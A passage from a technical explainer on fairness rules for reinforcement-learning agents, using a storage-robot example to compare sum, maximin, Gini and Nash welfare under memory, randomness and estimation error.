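3. Find the best policy for the new exponent, add it to the list, and repeat until p reaches 1.

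The search works because a power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at one exponent is at least α times the best score at a higher exponent, its score is also at least α times the best at every exponent in between. The maximum length of the list grows with ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. It doesn't grow with the number of people.

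Kim and colleagues tested this on aid for 12 groups of neighborhoods after a disaster, a taxi with four routes, and a health program for mothers in India. The health program sends automated voice messages, and the policy chooses the few women health workers can phone each week. The last three columns below give the lowest fraction of the best score that each list reached at any exponent.

| Setting | Policies on the list | Kim and colleagues' algorithm | Best policies for random exponents | Random policies |
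|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

No list needed more than 10 policies. Most of the computation goes into the search, which had to find the best policy for a given exponent 62 times to produce five policies for disaster aid. A method with only five such steps reached a fraction of 0.921 instead of 1.000. In all three settings, the algorithms picked from a fixed set of policies that the researchers had already trained, so the fractions compare each list with the best policy in that set and would be lower if measured against a better policy outside it.

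A high fraction can also hide a large difference for one person. In the storage example, Plan 3 alone reaches at least 92 percent of the best score on levels at every exponent up to 1. A designer who asked for 90 percent could get a list containing only Plan 3, which would not show that the sum rule would have filled Cem's workshop.

Plan 2 doesn't win at any of these exponents, although it wins on losses at every exponent above 1.11. With a portfolio, the designer therefore doesn't have to choose an exponent in advance, but still has to choose between losses and levels. Kim and colleagues' method also requires every reward to be above zero, so it can't be used on losses when some people are unharmed. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) proves similar results for minimizing costs, but applies them to deciding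 where to place facilities, not to training an agent.

### Who sets the weights

So far, researchers have mostly set the weights themselves. Siddique and colleagues used halving weights, which give the worst-off of 16 computers 32,768 times as much weight as the best-off. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents on feedback from several teachers, uses the same weights to measure how well one policy serves all the teachers. It describes the choice of welfare function and the treatment of the worst-off teacher as normative questions and leaves them to future work. With portfolios and adjustable weights, the decision is made by an operator, who may not be one of the people affected.

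If the bystanders vote on the weights, a majority can remove the protection that the weights were supposed to give a minority. Suppose the four people in the storage example vote on the top weight for losses, knowing that the robot will fill Cem's workshop if the weight is below 2/7 and line the corridor if it is above. Ana and Ben lose nothing under Plan 1 and 2 points under Plan 2, so they vote for a low weight. Dee does the same, because Plan 2 would take her from 4 to 2. Cem is outvoted three to one, and the robot fills his workshop. If they voted behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, Ana would have to consider that the workshop could be hers.

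## Training an agent under each rule

Once somebody has chosen a rule, the robot still has to learn a policy that scores well under it. For the sum rule, any standard reinforcement learning method will do. These methods rely on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state under the best policy to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ].

An agent can therefore choose an action by looking only at the next reward and the value of the next state. Past rewards don't affect the choice, because they add the same amount to every option's score. The sum rule keeps this property because the agent's reward at each step can be w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, where rᵢ is what person i gains or loses at that step.

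### A penalty paid at the end

The other rules cause no difficulty either, as long as the robot receives the penalty only when it stops. The considerate agent's aggregate F(s′) is one number attached to the final state, so the learning algorithm can use it like any other reward, whether the designer computes it with a sum, a minimum, a product or rank weights. Alamdari and colleagues could therefore train an agent on the worst-case value with ordinary Q-learning. Under maximin on losses, the storage robot would get −7α₂ for finishing with the crates in Cem's workshop and −2α₂ for finishing with them in the corridor.

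This works because the crates are still there when the robot stops, so the final state shows who has lost what. If the noise of the robot's drilling keeps Ben from working for a morning, the building may look no different afterwards. A value function counts only future rewards, so Ben's value in the final state won't reflect the lost morning.

### Harms that add up during the task

To include such harms, the robot has to count losses as they happen. Suppose it makes two noisy deliveries a day. The morning delivery goes to Ana's door or Ben's with equal probability, and that person loses 3 points. By the afternoon the building is quiet again, and the robot must choose a door for the second delivery. Ana would lose 2 points if it chose hers, and Ben would lose 3 if it chose his.

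Under the sum rule, the robot uses Ana's door, whatever happened in the morning. Under maximin on losses, its choice depends on the morning:

- If Ana had the morning delivery, using her door again would bring her loss to 5. Using Ben's leaves both of them at 3, so the robot uses Ben's.
- If Ben had the morning delivery, using his door again would bring his loss to 6. Using Ana's leaves her at 2 and him at 3, so the robot uses Ana's.

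The afternoon state is the same in both cases, but the best action is different because how much a delivery adds to the largest loss depends on who has already been disturbed. The afternoon state therefore has no single value, so the Bellman equation no longer applies.

Under the Nash rule, an agent that ignores the past can do very badly when there are many people. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which chance gives 1 point to one of n people, and the agent then gives 1 point to everyone except one person of its choice. An agent that remembers who got the first point can leave that person out, so everyone ends with 1 and the Nash product is 1. Without that memory, the agent leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. If it leaves out anyone else, that person ends with 0 and the Nash product is 0, so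 its average score is 1/n.

### Averaging before or after applying the rule

When chance plays a part, the designer also has to decide whether to average over possible runs before or after applying the rule. If Rᵢ is person i's total in one run and W is the rule, the two possible objectives are:

- welfare of expected returns: W( E[R₁], …, E[Rₙ] );
- expected welfare of returns: E[ W( R₁, …, Rₙ ) ].

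They are equal for the sum rule, and for every rule if nothing is random. In the delivery example, maximin on losses gives different answers under the two objectives:

| Whose door the robot uses in the afternoon | Ana's expected loss | Ben's expected loss | Largest expected loss | Average of the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ana's | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Ana's with probability 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
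| The door not used in the morning | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that minimizes the largest expected loss can toss a weighted coin and needs no memory. The coin toss makes Ana's and Ben's expected losses equal, but on an average day one of them loses 4.2 points. A robot that minimizes the average of each day's largest loss keeps track of what happened in the morning.

Kim and colleagues suggest using expected welfare when the result of a single run matters most, and the welfare of expected returns when an agent runs many times and its rewards accumulate. For side effects, it also matters whether the same people are affected each time. If the robot works in one building for a year, Ana's and Ben's losses will roughly even out, but if it visits a different building every day, someone who suffers a large loss has no later run to make up for it.

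Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair when every run is unfair, as with the coin toss between Ana and Ben that leaves one with 1 point and the other with 9.

But expected welfare also has a weakness, because it is the same whether a robot always harms the same person or harms a different person each time. The table below compares that coin toss with two other policies, one that always gives Ana 9 and Ben 1 and one that gives them 4 each.

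| Score | Always 9 and 1 | Coin toss | 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product of expected returns | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| Expected sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Lowest expected logarithm | 0 | 1.10 | 1.39 |

The last row is an example of a combined objective from *AETDICE*. This kind of objective applies one function to the results of each run, averages over runs, and then applies a second function to the averages. Here the first function is the logarithm, which penalizes a very low result in any run, and the second is the minimum, which penalizes leaving the same person behind every time. The combined objective ranks the even result first and the coin toss above the policy that always favours Ana, which seems the most defensible of the three orders.

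A considerate agent with a terminal penalty mixes the two objectives. It averages F over the final states it might reach, but each value function inside F is already an average over what happens after that state. Under the Nash product, the agent would therefore choose the coin toss only if the coin lands after the agent has stopped. If the coin lands earlier, the final state is worth 9 whoever wins, and the agent prefers to give each bystander 4.

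### Planning with frequencies

To maximize the welfare of expected returns, a planner can work with frequencies instead of values. Let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in state s at step h and takes action a. Person i's expected return is then

E[Rᵢ] = Σ q_h(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions.

This is linear in q, and so are the conditions that make a set of frequencies possible. The frequencies at the first step must match the starting state, and the probability of being in a state at step h + 1 must equal the probability of moving into it from step h. The planner therefore maximizes W over a solid with flat sides, the same kind that Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia drew random policies from. If W is concave, as it is for maximin, generalized Gini welfare and the sum of logarithms, every local maximum is global, and standard solvers can find it. For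 maximin, the task becomes a linear program that finds the largest z for which every person's expected return is at least z.

The best policy takes action a in state s with probability q_h(s, a) divided by its total over all actions in that state. Under the sum rule, at least one best policy never randomizes. Under the other rules, the planner may have to randomize, as in the second row of the delivery table. It also has to choose all the probabilities together, because the value of sparing Ana in one state depends on how she fares in the others.

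### Keeping a record of who has lost what

Expected welfare requires memory, and the usual solution is to make the record part of the state. The robot carries a list R of everyone's totals so far, and its reward for a step is the change in welfare:

W(R + r) − W(R).

These changes add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, so ordinary reinforcement learning works again. In the afternoon of the delivery example, the reward for using Ana's door is −2 if she had the morning delivery, because the largest loss rises from 3 to 5. The reward is 0 if Ben had it. *DECAF* uses a similar reward for its agents.

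Recording each person's losses makes the state space much larger. If four people can each have lost any whole number of points from 0 to 10, every state of the building becomes 14,641 states. With ten people, it becomes about 26 billion. A designer can save memory by recording only the harms that leave no trace. Lasting harms don't need a separate record because they are already part of the building's state, as when crates in a workshop show that Cem has lost his space.

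*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes shrinking the record of past losses at each step, which keeps it within fixed bounds however long the task lasts. If it shrinks by 10 percent per step, a loss of 3 points counts as only about 0.4 points twenty steps later. This has the same drawback as resetting the baseline every week, because a robot could harm Cem repeatedly if it waited long enough in between.

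The designer may also care about fairness before the task is over. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes long-term fairness from fairness at every moment or at regular intervals. If a robot disturbs Ana for six months and then Ben for six months, their losses are equal at the end of the year, but Ana would have had good reason to complain after the first six months.

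Even with a perfect record, the best policy can be hard to find. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare in every case, unless P = NP. This holds even in small environments without chance events. Their proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible goods, into a task for an agent:

1. List the goods in any order, and make each one a state.
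2. In each state, let the agent choose who gets that good, and reward that person with what the good is worth to her.
3. The agent's choices now amount to a division of the goods, and the Nash product of the returns is the Nash product of that division.

An efficient method for training the agent would therefore also be an efficient method for dividing the goods, and earlier work had shown that no such method can exceed some fixed degree of accuracy. With 20 goods and four people, the environment has only 20 states and four actions, but there are about a trillion ways to divide the goods. The welfare of expected returns is easier to maximize because the agent can split a good by lottery, giving each person a one-in-four chance of getting it.

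The theorem is about the worst case, and Fan and colleagues leave open how close an efficient algorithm can get. The maximin rule can be difficult in the same way as the Nash product. If the robot must assign deliveries of different sizes to two equally affected people, minimizing the larger loss can mean dividing the deliveries into two groups of equal total size, the same problem that made it hard for the power company to share electricity.

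The Q-learning method of Fan and colleagues, which did well in the taxi tests, stores a separate estimate of each person's future return for every state and action. It adds these estimates to each person's return so far and picks the action with the highest resulting welfare. The estimates provably converge, but they are calculated as if the agent will ignore the past from the next step onwards. They therefore underestimate what an agent with a memory could achieve, and the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be the best one.

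Training an agent on the combined objective in *AETDICE* requires both the record of past rewards and the concave program. The state space is then usually too large to solve the program exactly, so *AETDICE* approximates the solution from a fixed set of recorded runs.

### Learning in an unfamiliar building

So far the planner has known how the building works. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) studies an agent that has to learn how its environment works. The agent has T runs of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions, and at every step each of n people receives between 0 and 1 points. The agent keeps a range of models that fit what it has seen and plans as though the most favourable one were true. If that model is wrong, the next run provides evidence against it.

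Regret measures how much the agent loses while it learns. It is the gap between the best policy's welfare and the welfare of the policy the agent used, added up over all the runs. Mandal and Gan apply each rule to expected returns and prove these bounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Rule | Regret of their algorithm is at most | Regret of any algorithm can be at least |
|---|---|---|
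| Maximin | H² · S · √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalized Gini welfare | H² · S · √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash product | n · Hⁿ⁺¹ · S · √(AT) | n · (H/2)ⁿ · √(SAT) |

All the bounds grow with the square root of T, so the average gap per run halves when the agent has four times as many runs. The Nash product's bounds also grow exponentially with the number of people. With 10 steps and four people, its upper bound is 4,000 times maximin's.

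Most of that difference comes from the scale of the score. With 10 steps, the lowest of four returns can be at most 10, but their product can reach 10,000. As a share of the highest possible score, the upper bound for the Nash product is only four times maximin's, or n times with n people. Mandal and Gan also attribute the growth to the product's scale. The table is a reason not to train on the raw product, but it doesn't show that a robot needs exponentially more practice to learn the Nash rule. It also doesn't cover the sum of logarithms, which has other problems when someone's return is close to zero.

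The rules rank differently on computation time. Mandal and Gan can plan efficiently for maximin and the Nash product, but their program for generalized Gini welfare has one constraint for every possible ranking of the people, which is 24 constraints for four people and more than 3.6 million for ten. They suspect a faster approximation exists.

They also give a method for maximin that trains the agent only on weighted sums. After each run, the weights shift towards the people who are doing worst, and the agent trains on the new sum. If the robot has been using Ana's door, her weight rises until the robot switches to Ben's, and then his weight rises. Over many runs their losses even out, although no fixed weights would give the robot a reason to take turns. The regret bound for this method is smaller by a factor of H, but it uses a weaker definition of regret. This definition adds up each person's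 returns over all the runs before taking the minimum, which suits a robot that keeps returning to the same people.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a related approach to train language models on several goals, such as safety and helpfulness. They define a set of acceptable average scores and repeatedly move the model towards it, using only a weighted sum of the scores at each step. If a separate model for each goal already exists, one version of the method needs almost no further training.

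### Adjusting a robot that has already been trained

A designer may have a robot that was trained on the sum and want to make it fairer without starting again. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the original policy π unchanged and train a second, smaller network on recorded runs. For each action, this network estimates the future change in generalized Gini welfare, given the state s and everyone's totals so far, R. The robot then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

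π(a | s) · exp( λ · Q(s, R, a) ),

where Q is the network's estimate and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. With λ = 0, the robot behaves as before.

In a conservation task with two species, the adjusted agents had the lowest inequality of all the methods tested and the highest population of the scarcer species. The results were much weaker in two tasks with more objectives. In one, the agent harvests four crops, and in the other, it collects three kinds of objects in a maze with four rooms. These are the average returns for PPO, a standard learning algorithm:

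| Version of PPO | Crops: total | Crops: lowest | Crops: highest | Maze: total | Maze: lowest | Maze: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Trained on the sum, then adjusted | 804 | 0.03 | 724 | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Trained on generalized Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 | 280 | 57 | 146 |

The adjustment raised the total for the crops by 104 points, but almost none of this went to the crop with the lowest return, which stayed close to zero. The higher total is surprising because the original agent had trained only on the total, so it probably hadn't finished learning. Training on Gini welfare from the start protected the worst-off crop much better with PPO, but with two other standard algorithms the lowest return stayed below 0.1.

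One likely reason for the weak results is that the network estimates what will happen if the robot returns to roughly its old behavior after the next action. A single step towards a neglected crop looks useless if the old policy would immediately turn the robot around. The adjustment also can't make the robot take an action that has zero probability under the original policy.

Siddique and colleagues argue for the welfare of expected returns because the welfare function is nonlinear, so expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness". They don't develop the argument, though a case like the robot that always harms the same person would support it. But their own method uses the other objective, since the network learns from step-by-step changes in welfare that add up to the expected welfare of returns. In their proof, they treat the two objectives as equivalent, which is generally true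 only when there are no chance events. In the delivery example, a robot trained this way with maximin would remember the morning and reduce the average of the largest loss to 3. Its largest expected loss would also be 3, compared with 2.7 for a weighted coin.

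## How estimation error affects each rule

The examples so far gave the storage robot each bystander's exact loss. A real robot would have to estimate these losses from limited data. Even if its errors average zero for every person, they can bias its choice of plan, and the bias depends on the rule.

### Two biases

One bias comes from choosing between plans. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options that are all worth 0. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one she has overestimated.

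The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 point apart and 0.21 when they are 2 points apart (originally 0.22 and 0.05). The curse grows slowly with the number of options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected largest of N unit errors is at most √(2 ln N). This bound is 3.7 for a thousand options and 5.3 for a million. A robot in training compares a great many policies, so it has many chances to find one whose harm it has underestimated.

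The other bias comes from taking the worst of many noisy estimates. Suppose a plan harms nobody, but the robot's estimate of each person's loss has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. Maximin on losses scores the plan by the largest estimated loss, which averages 1.54 points for 10 people and 2.51 for 100.

Under maximin, the two biases partly offset each other. Suppose the robot chooses among three harmless plans that each affect 100 people. The largest apparent loss averages 2.51 under each plan, and picking the plan where it is lowest lowers the average to about 2.2, so the chosen plan still looks harmful. Under the sum rule, only the optimizer's curse applies. The error in each total has a standard deviation of 10, so the chosen plan appears to benefit people by 8.5 points on average.

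### A harmless plan against a known harm

Now suppose the robot has two plans. Plan X harms nobody, but every estimate of a loss under it has an independent unit error. Plan Y harms one person, and the robot knows exactly how much. The robot should pick Plan X under either rule. If Plan Y's harm is h and n people are affected by Plan X, the robot wrongly picks Plan Y with these probabilities:

- sum rule: 1 − Φ(h/√n);
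- maximin on losses: 1 − Φ(h)ⁿ.

Φ(h) is the probability that a unit error is below h.

| Bystanders under Plan X | Harm under Plan Y | Sum rule picks Plan Y | Maximin picks Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% | 21% |
| 100 | 2 | 42% | 90% |
| 100 | 3 | 38% | 13% |
| 100 | 5 | 31% | Under 0.01% |

With 10 bystanders, maximin does slightly better than the sum. With 100, maximin almost always makes the wrong choice when the known harm is 2, because a single error above 2 makes Plan X look worse. But it rarely makes the wrong choice once the known harm is well above 2.51. The sum's mistakes depend much less on the size of that harm, because an error of 10 points in the total can hide a difference of 2 or 5.

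Maximin's score is more accurate than the sum's. Harada, Ito and Sumita (2025) prove in *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* that the minimum or maximum of several estimates is never off by more than the largest individual error. A sum can be off by all the errors added together. But the sum is as likely to be too low as too high, while maximin's score is nearly always too high when nobody is harmed.

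A robot using maximin therefore avoids plans that affect many people or people it knows little about. Suppose one plan affects ten newcomers, none of whom loses anything, and the robot's estimates for them have unit errors. Ana loses 1 point under the other plan, and the robot knows her value function exactly. Ana bears the loss 82 percent of the time under maximin, compared with 38 percent under the sum. This might be reasonable caution towards the newcomers, but Ana loses out because the robot knows her well.

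The figures for the sum assume that apparent gains can offset apparent losses. If the designer caps each person's gains at zero, only the errors that look like harm count. These add an average of 0.4 points per person, so a harmless plan that affects 100 people appears to cause a total loss of 40. With a known harm of 2, the capped sum picks Plan Y about 86 percent of the time with 10 bystanders and almost always with 100. The cap barely affects maximin here, so the capped sum does worse than maximin at both sizes. If the robot has several estimates for the same person, it can reduce this bias by averaging them before applying the cap.

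### Shared errors

The errors may not be independent. If the robot learns everyone's value function with the same program, and the program doesn't recognize that drilling is a nuisance, it will underestimate everybody's loss at once. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study the same problem with language models that judge responses. For n estimates with standard deviation σ and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the mean error is

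σ² · ( 1/n + ρ · (n − 1)/n ).

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of only 0.1, averaging 100 estimates reduces error only about as much as averaging nine independent ones.

Here is how correlation changes the comparison with 100 bystanders and a known harm of 2:

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total | Sum rule picks Plan Y | Maximin picks Plan Y |
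|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 42% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 71 | 49% | 38% |
| 1 | 100 | 49% | 2% |

Maximin does better with shared errors, because 100 identical errors give the robot one chance of a false alarm instead of 100. The sum does worse than its column shows. With fully shared errors, it picks Plan Y 31 percent of the time even if Plan Y takes 50 points from somebody, whereas with independent errors it almost never makes that choice. Shared errors can also hide real harm. If the program underestimates each of 100 losses by 1 point, the total is 100 points too low, but the largest loss is only 1 point too low.

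A designer can't find such errors by checking whether the estimates disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone, so the designer needs outside evidence, such as asking a few bystanders how they were affected. If the designer compares every judge with one noisy check, the noise in the check looks exactly like an error that the judges share. Two checks with independent errors solve this, because only the judges' own errors show up in both comparisons. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two very different checks rather than two similar language models.

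### The Nash product near zero

Cousins shows that the Nash product can be much harder to estimate than an average. In his example, everyone in one group has a utility of 1, while people in a second group have a utility of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The score is the geometric mean of the two groups' averages, √p, so it is 0.1 when p is 0.01. But a sample of 100 people from the second group is all zeros 37 percent of the time, and the estimated score is then 0. In that case, the ordinary average of the two groups would be off by only 0.005. If the groups can have unequal weights, no fixed sample size is enough for every case.

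The power means that Cousins recommends for losses, which have exponents of 1 or more, don't have this problem. Their error is never larger than the largest error for any one group.

The sum of logarithms is also biased. Suppose Dee's gain over her disagreement point is 2, and the robot is equally likely to estimate it as 1 or 3. The average of ln 1 and ln 3 is 0.55, but ln 2 is 0.69, so on average a plan that leaves her at 2 looks worse than it is. For Ana, with a gain of 10 and estimates of 9 or 11, the difference is only 0.005. Noise therefore makes the robot more protective of people near their disagreement points. If an estimate is zero or below, its logarithm is undefined, and with normal errors of standard deviation 1 this happens to Dee about 2 percent of the time. The raw product of independent, unbiased estimates has the right average, but it still can't handle negative gains.

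### Gini weights on the wrong people

Generalized Gini welfare puts the largest weight on whoever appears to have lost most, so it has a milder version of maximin's bias. With four unharmed people, unit errors and weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the apparent weighted loss averages 0.34, compared with 0 under equal weights and 1.03 under maximin.

Noise can also give the weights to the wrong people, so the robot may focus on protecting somebody who only appears to be worst off. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured a related effect in language models that judge travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They reworded each plan in 55 ways without changing its content. When they asked a judge to give every traveller a satisfaction score and a weight, the weights changed with the wording.

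In groups of eight, these shifts explained only about 5 percent of the variance in the scores. But they moved a plan's score by an average of 14 percent of the typical spread between wordings, and by 38 percent or more in the worst 5 percent of cases. The effect is larger when some travellers are much more satisfied than others, because moving weight between two equally satisfied people doesn't change the score. The choice of rule also matters most in these cases.

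Zheng and colleagues solve the problem by setting each person's weight before the judge sees any plan. A designer can't do this with generalized Gini welfare, because people's ranks depend on the plan. But she could use one set of data to rank people under each plan and another to estimate their losses.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how large losses usually are, and moves each estimate towards it. With normal errors, the new estimate is

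μ + k · (estimate − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here μ is the average true loss, τ is the standard deviation of true losses, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Noisier estimates move closer to μ. If μ is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, every estimate shrinks by half. With 100 bystanders and a known harm of 2, this shrinkage reduces how often maximin picks Plan Y from 90 percent to 0.3 percent, and how often the sum picks it from 42 percent to 34 percent.

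But shrinking can hide a serious loss. Suppose Plan X really takes 3 points from Cem. His shrunken estimate averages 1.5 and exceeds 2 only 16 percent of the time, so the robot usually picks Plan X unless someone else's estimate is very high. This is a mistake under maximin, since Plan Y would take at most 2 points from any one person.

It also matters whether the designer wants to limit the largest expected loss or the expected largest loss. Shrinking helps with the largest expected loss. But if people's true losses have a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 100 averages 2.51, so somebody would probably lose more than 2 points. A designer who wants to limit the expected largest loss then has good reason to avoid Plan X.

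The prior can also be wrong for a minority. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares learning each group's preferences separately with pooling everyone's answers, which is like shrinking all the groups to one average. It uses distortion to measure lost welfare, so lower is better. With moderately noisy simulated answers about coffee, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.09 with separate estimates and 1.23 with pooled ones. But at the two noisiest settings, one version of the separate method did slightly worse on the coffee data than a uniform baseline, so separate estimates are useful only if there is enough data for each group.

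### Confidence bounds and where to collect data

Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner’s Problem*, shows that most welfare and loss scores have no unbiased estimator. He suggests replacing each estimated loss with an upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus a margin of error. With high probability, the true score is then no worse than the score the robot calculates.

Using upper bounds guards against the optimizer's curse, because the robot can no longer favor a plan just because its losses are poorly understood. But it also makes maximin even more pessimistic. If the robot adds a margin of 2 to each estimate under Plan X, it picks Plan Y 99.9 percent of the time with only 10 bystanders. Upper bounds are useful to a designer who wants a guarantee and accepts that the robot will reject many harmless plans.

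Harada and colleagues instead use bounds that are optimistic about benefits. In their example, a company repeatedly rents out items such as clothes and learns how much a customer values an item only after she has had it. The company gives priority to customers who might value an item highly, because letting them try it shows whether they do. That is reasonable for clothes, but a robot that explored this way would fill Cem's workshop to find out how much he minds.

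Collecting more data reduces the bias under every rule, but the rule affects whom the designer should collect it from. Cousins gives an example of two groups with levels of 1 and 10. Under maximin, once the second group's level is known to within 9 points, more data about that group has no value, because only the first group can be worst off. The sum depends on the average error across groups, so more data about the second group is still useful. Sampling everyone equally can leave the robot with poor estimates for the people whose losses decide the outcome.

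Estimation errors for small groups are a particular risk when the robot also uses the data to optimize its plan. In his earlier paper, Cousins trained a program to predict people's incomes while minimizing a power mean of five racial groups' losses. As he raised the exponent from 1 to 32, the program did better for the groups it had served worst, but the gap between its training results and its results on new data generally widened, because small groups with large losses had more influence. A plan can therefore appear to treat a small group fairly mainly because the robot has fitted the errors in that group's data.

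### The mean or the minimum of several estimates

Researchers who train AI models on learned rewards often build several reward models and combine their scores. These scores are estimates of one quantity rather than the welfare of several people, but the mathematics is similar. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the common methods from a single rule, in which an imaginary adversary makes the reward as low as it can within a limit. The result is the mean if the adversary has no freedom, the minimum if it has unlimited freedom, and, between these extremes with normally distributed errors, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Unlike the minimum, this last version doesn't keep falling just because the designer adds more models of the same quality.

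Recent evidence doesn't favour the minimum in every case. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) tested a planner on a simulated four-legged robot. The planner worked much better when it took the minimum over several models during updates and the median when evaluating plans than when it took the median during updates and the maximum when evaluating plans. With the maximum, it chose plans that looked good to only one model. The test shows that optimism is dangerous, but neither version used the mean.

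*Averaging Bias* (2026) compares the mean with the minimum in a different task, in which five language models judged whether each sentence of a summary was faithful to its source. Across four sets of summaries, the mean of the sentence scores matched human ratings at least as well as the minimum overall, although some of the smaller judges did better with the minimum on some sets. But the human raters seem to have averaged too, letting good sentences make up for a false one, so this result doesn't show that the mean is the better measure of faithfulness. Experiments on combining people's losses could have the same problem if the designer scores the results with one of the rules she is comparing.

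### Separate data for choosing and checking

A designer can also split the data in two. Under the sum rule, she uses the first half to choose a plan and the second to estimate its total loss. This estimate is free of the optimizer's curse because its errors did not influence the choice. Afrin and Shihab similarly use one part of the data to fit the combination of judges and another to certify how large its errors can be.

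Under maximin, the robot can also use the first half of the data to identify the person who appears to lose most under each plan, and the second half to estimate that person's loss. For Plan X, the estimate from the second half averages 0 however many people are affected. Each half has less data, so the standard deviation of its errors rises from 1 to about 1.4. Even so, the robot wrongly picks Plan Y only 8 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for 100 bystanders when it uses all the data for both steps.

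Splitting the data makes it easier to miss a real victim. If Plan X takes 3 points from Cem and nothing from the other 99 people, Cem looks worst off in the first half of the data only about 36 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the robot checks the loss of someone who hasn't been harmed, and Plan X usually looks safe.

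## Several possible goals of one person, or several people

The robot may also be unsure what a bystander wants. If Ana has just started using the shared room, she might want to build furniture there or to practise dancing, and each goal gives her a different value function. The considerate agent's formulas use a set of value functions with a probability for each. Alamdari and colleagues allow this set to contain one function for each of many people, all the possible functions of one person, or a mixture of the two.

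In their mail-room experiment, the robot earns 80 percent of the bonus for leaving the key where four of the five agents can get it. The robot doesn't know which of the five will come for a package, so 80 percent is the chance that the visitor can get the key. But the bonus would be the same if all five came and one of them could never get it.

### People with many possible goals

Suppose the program has one candidate value function each for Ana, Ben and Dee but ten for Cem, and it gives all 13 the same probability. Cem's ten candidates agree about the three storage plans and differ only on other matters. Under the sum rule, Cem then counts as ten people, which has the same effect as multiplying his values by 10. The robot therefore switches from Plan 1 to Plan 2, as it would with only two candidates for Cem.

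Rescaling Cem's values doesn't affect the Nash product, but counting him ten times does, because his gain then enters the product ten times. With every disagreement point at zero, the robot switches from Plan 3 to Plan 2 once Cem has four candidates. A designer can prevent this under either rule by giving each person the same total weight and dividing it among that person's candidates.

Identical copies don't affect maximin's result, but a single unusual candidate can, however improbable it is. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Ana has a goal for which the shared room is essential, so that Plan 3 would leave her at 1 instead of 7. Her average under Plan 3 falls only to 6.94, but the plan's lowest value falls from 4 to 1. The robot therefore fills Cem's workshop, where the lowest value is 3, and would do so even if the chance were one in a million.

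Ignoring every goal below some probability doesn't solve the problem. If the program splits a goal with a probability of 5 percent into ten variants of 0.5 percent each, a 1 percent cutoff removes all ten.

### The order of the two steps

Suppose the robot can leave a workbench in the shared room or take it away, and Ana is equally likely to want to build furniture or to dance. If the workbench stays, Ana's value is 8 if she wants to build and 0 if she wants to dance, and Ben's is 3. If the robot removes it, each has a value of 2.5. Under maximin, the robot leaves the workbench if it averages over Ana's goals before taking the minimum (3 against 2.5), but removes it if it averages afterward (1.5 against 2.5).

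| Order of the steps | Leave the workbench | Remove it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the minimum over all value functions | 0 | 2.5 | Remove it |
| Take the minimum across people for each of Ana's goals, then average | 1.5 | 2.5 | Remove it |
| Average within each person, then take the minimum | 3 | 2.5 | Leave it |

The sum rule gives 7 for leaving the workbench and 5 for removing it, whichever step comes first. Maximin scores cannot fall from top to bottom of a column, because each row lets good results offset more of the bad ones than the row above. In the last row, Ana's possible 8 offsets her possible 0, so Ben, at 3, counts as the worst off.

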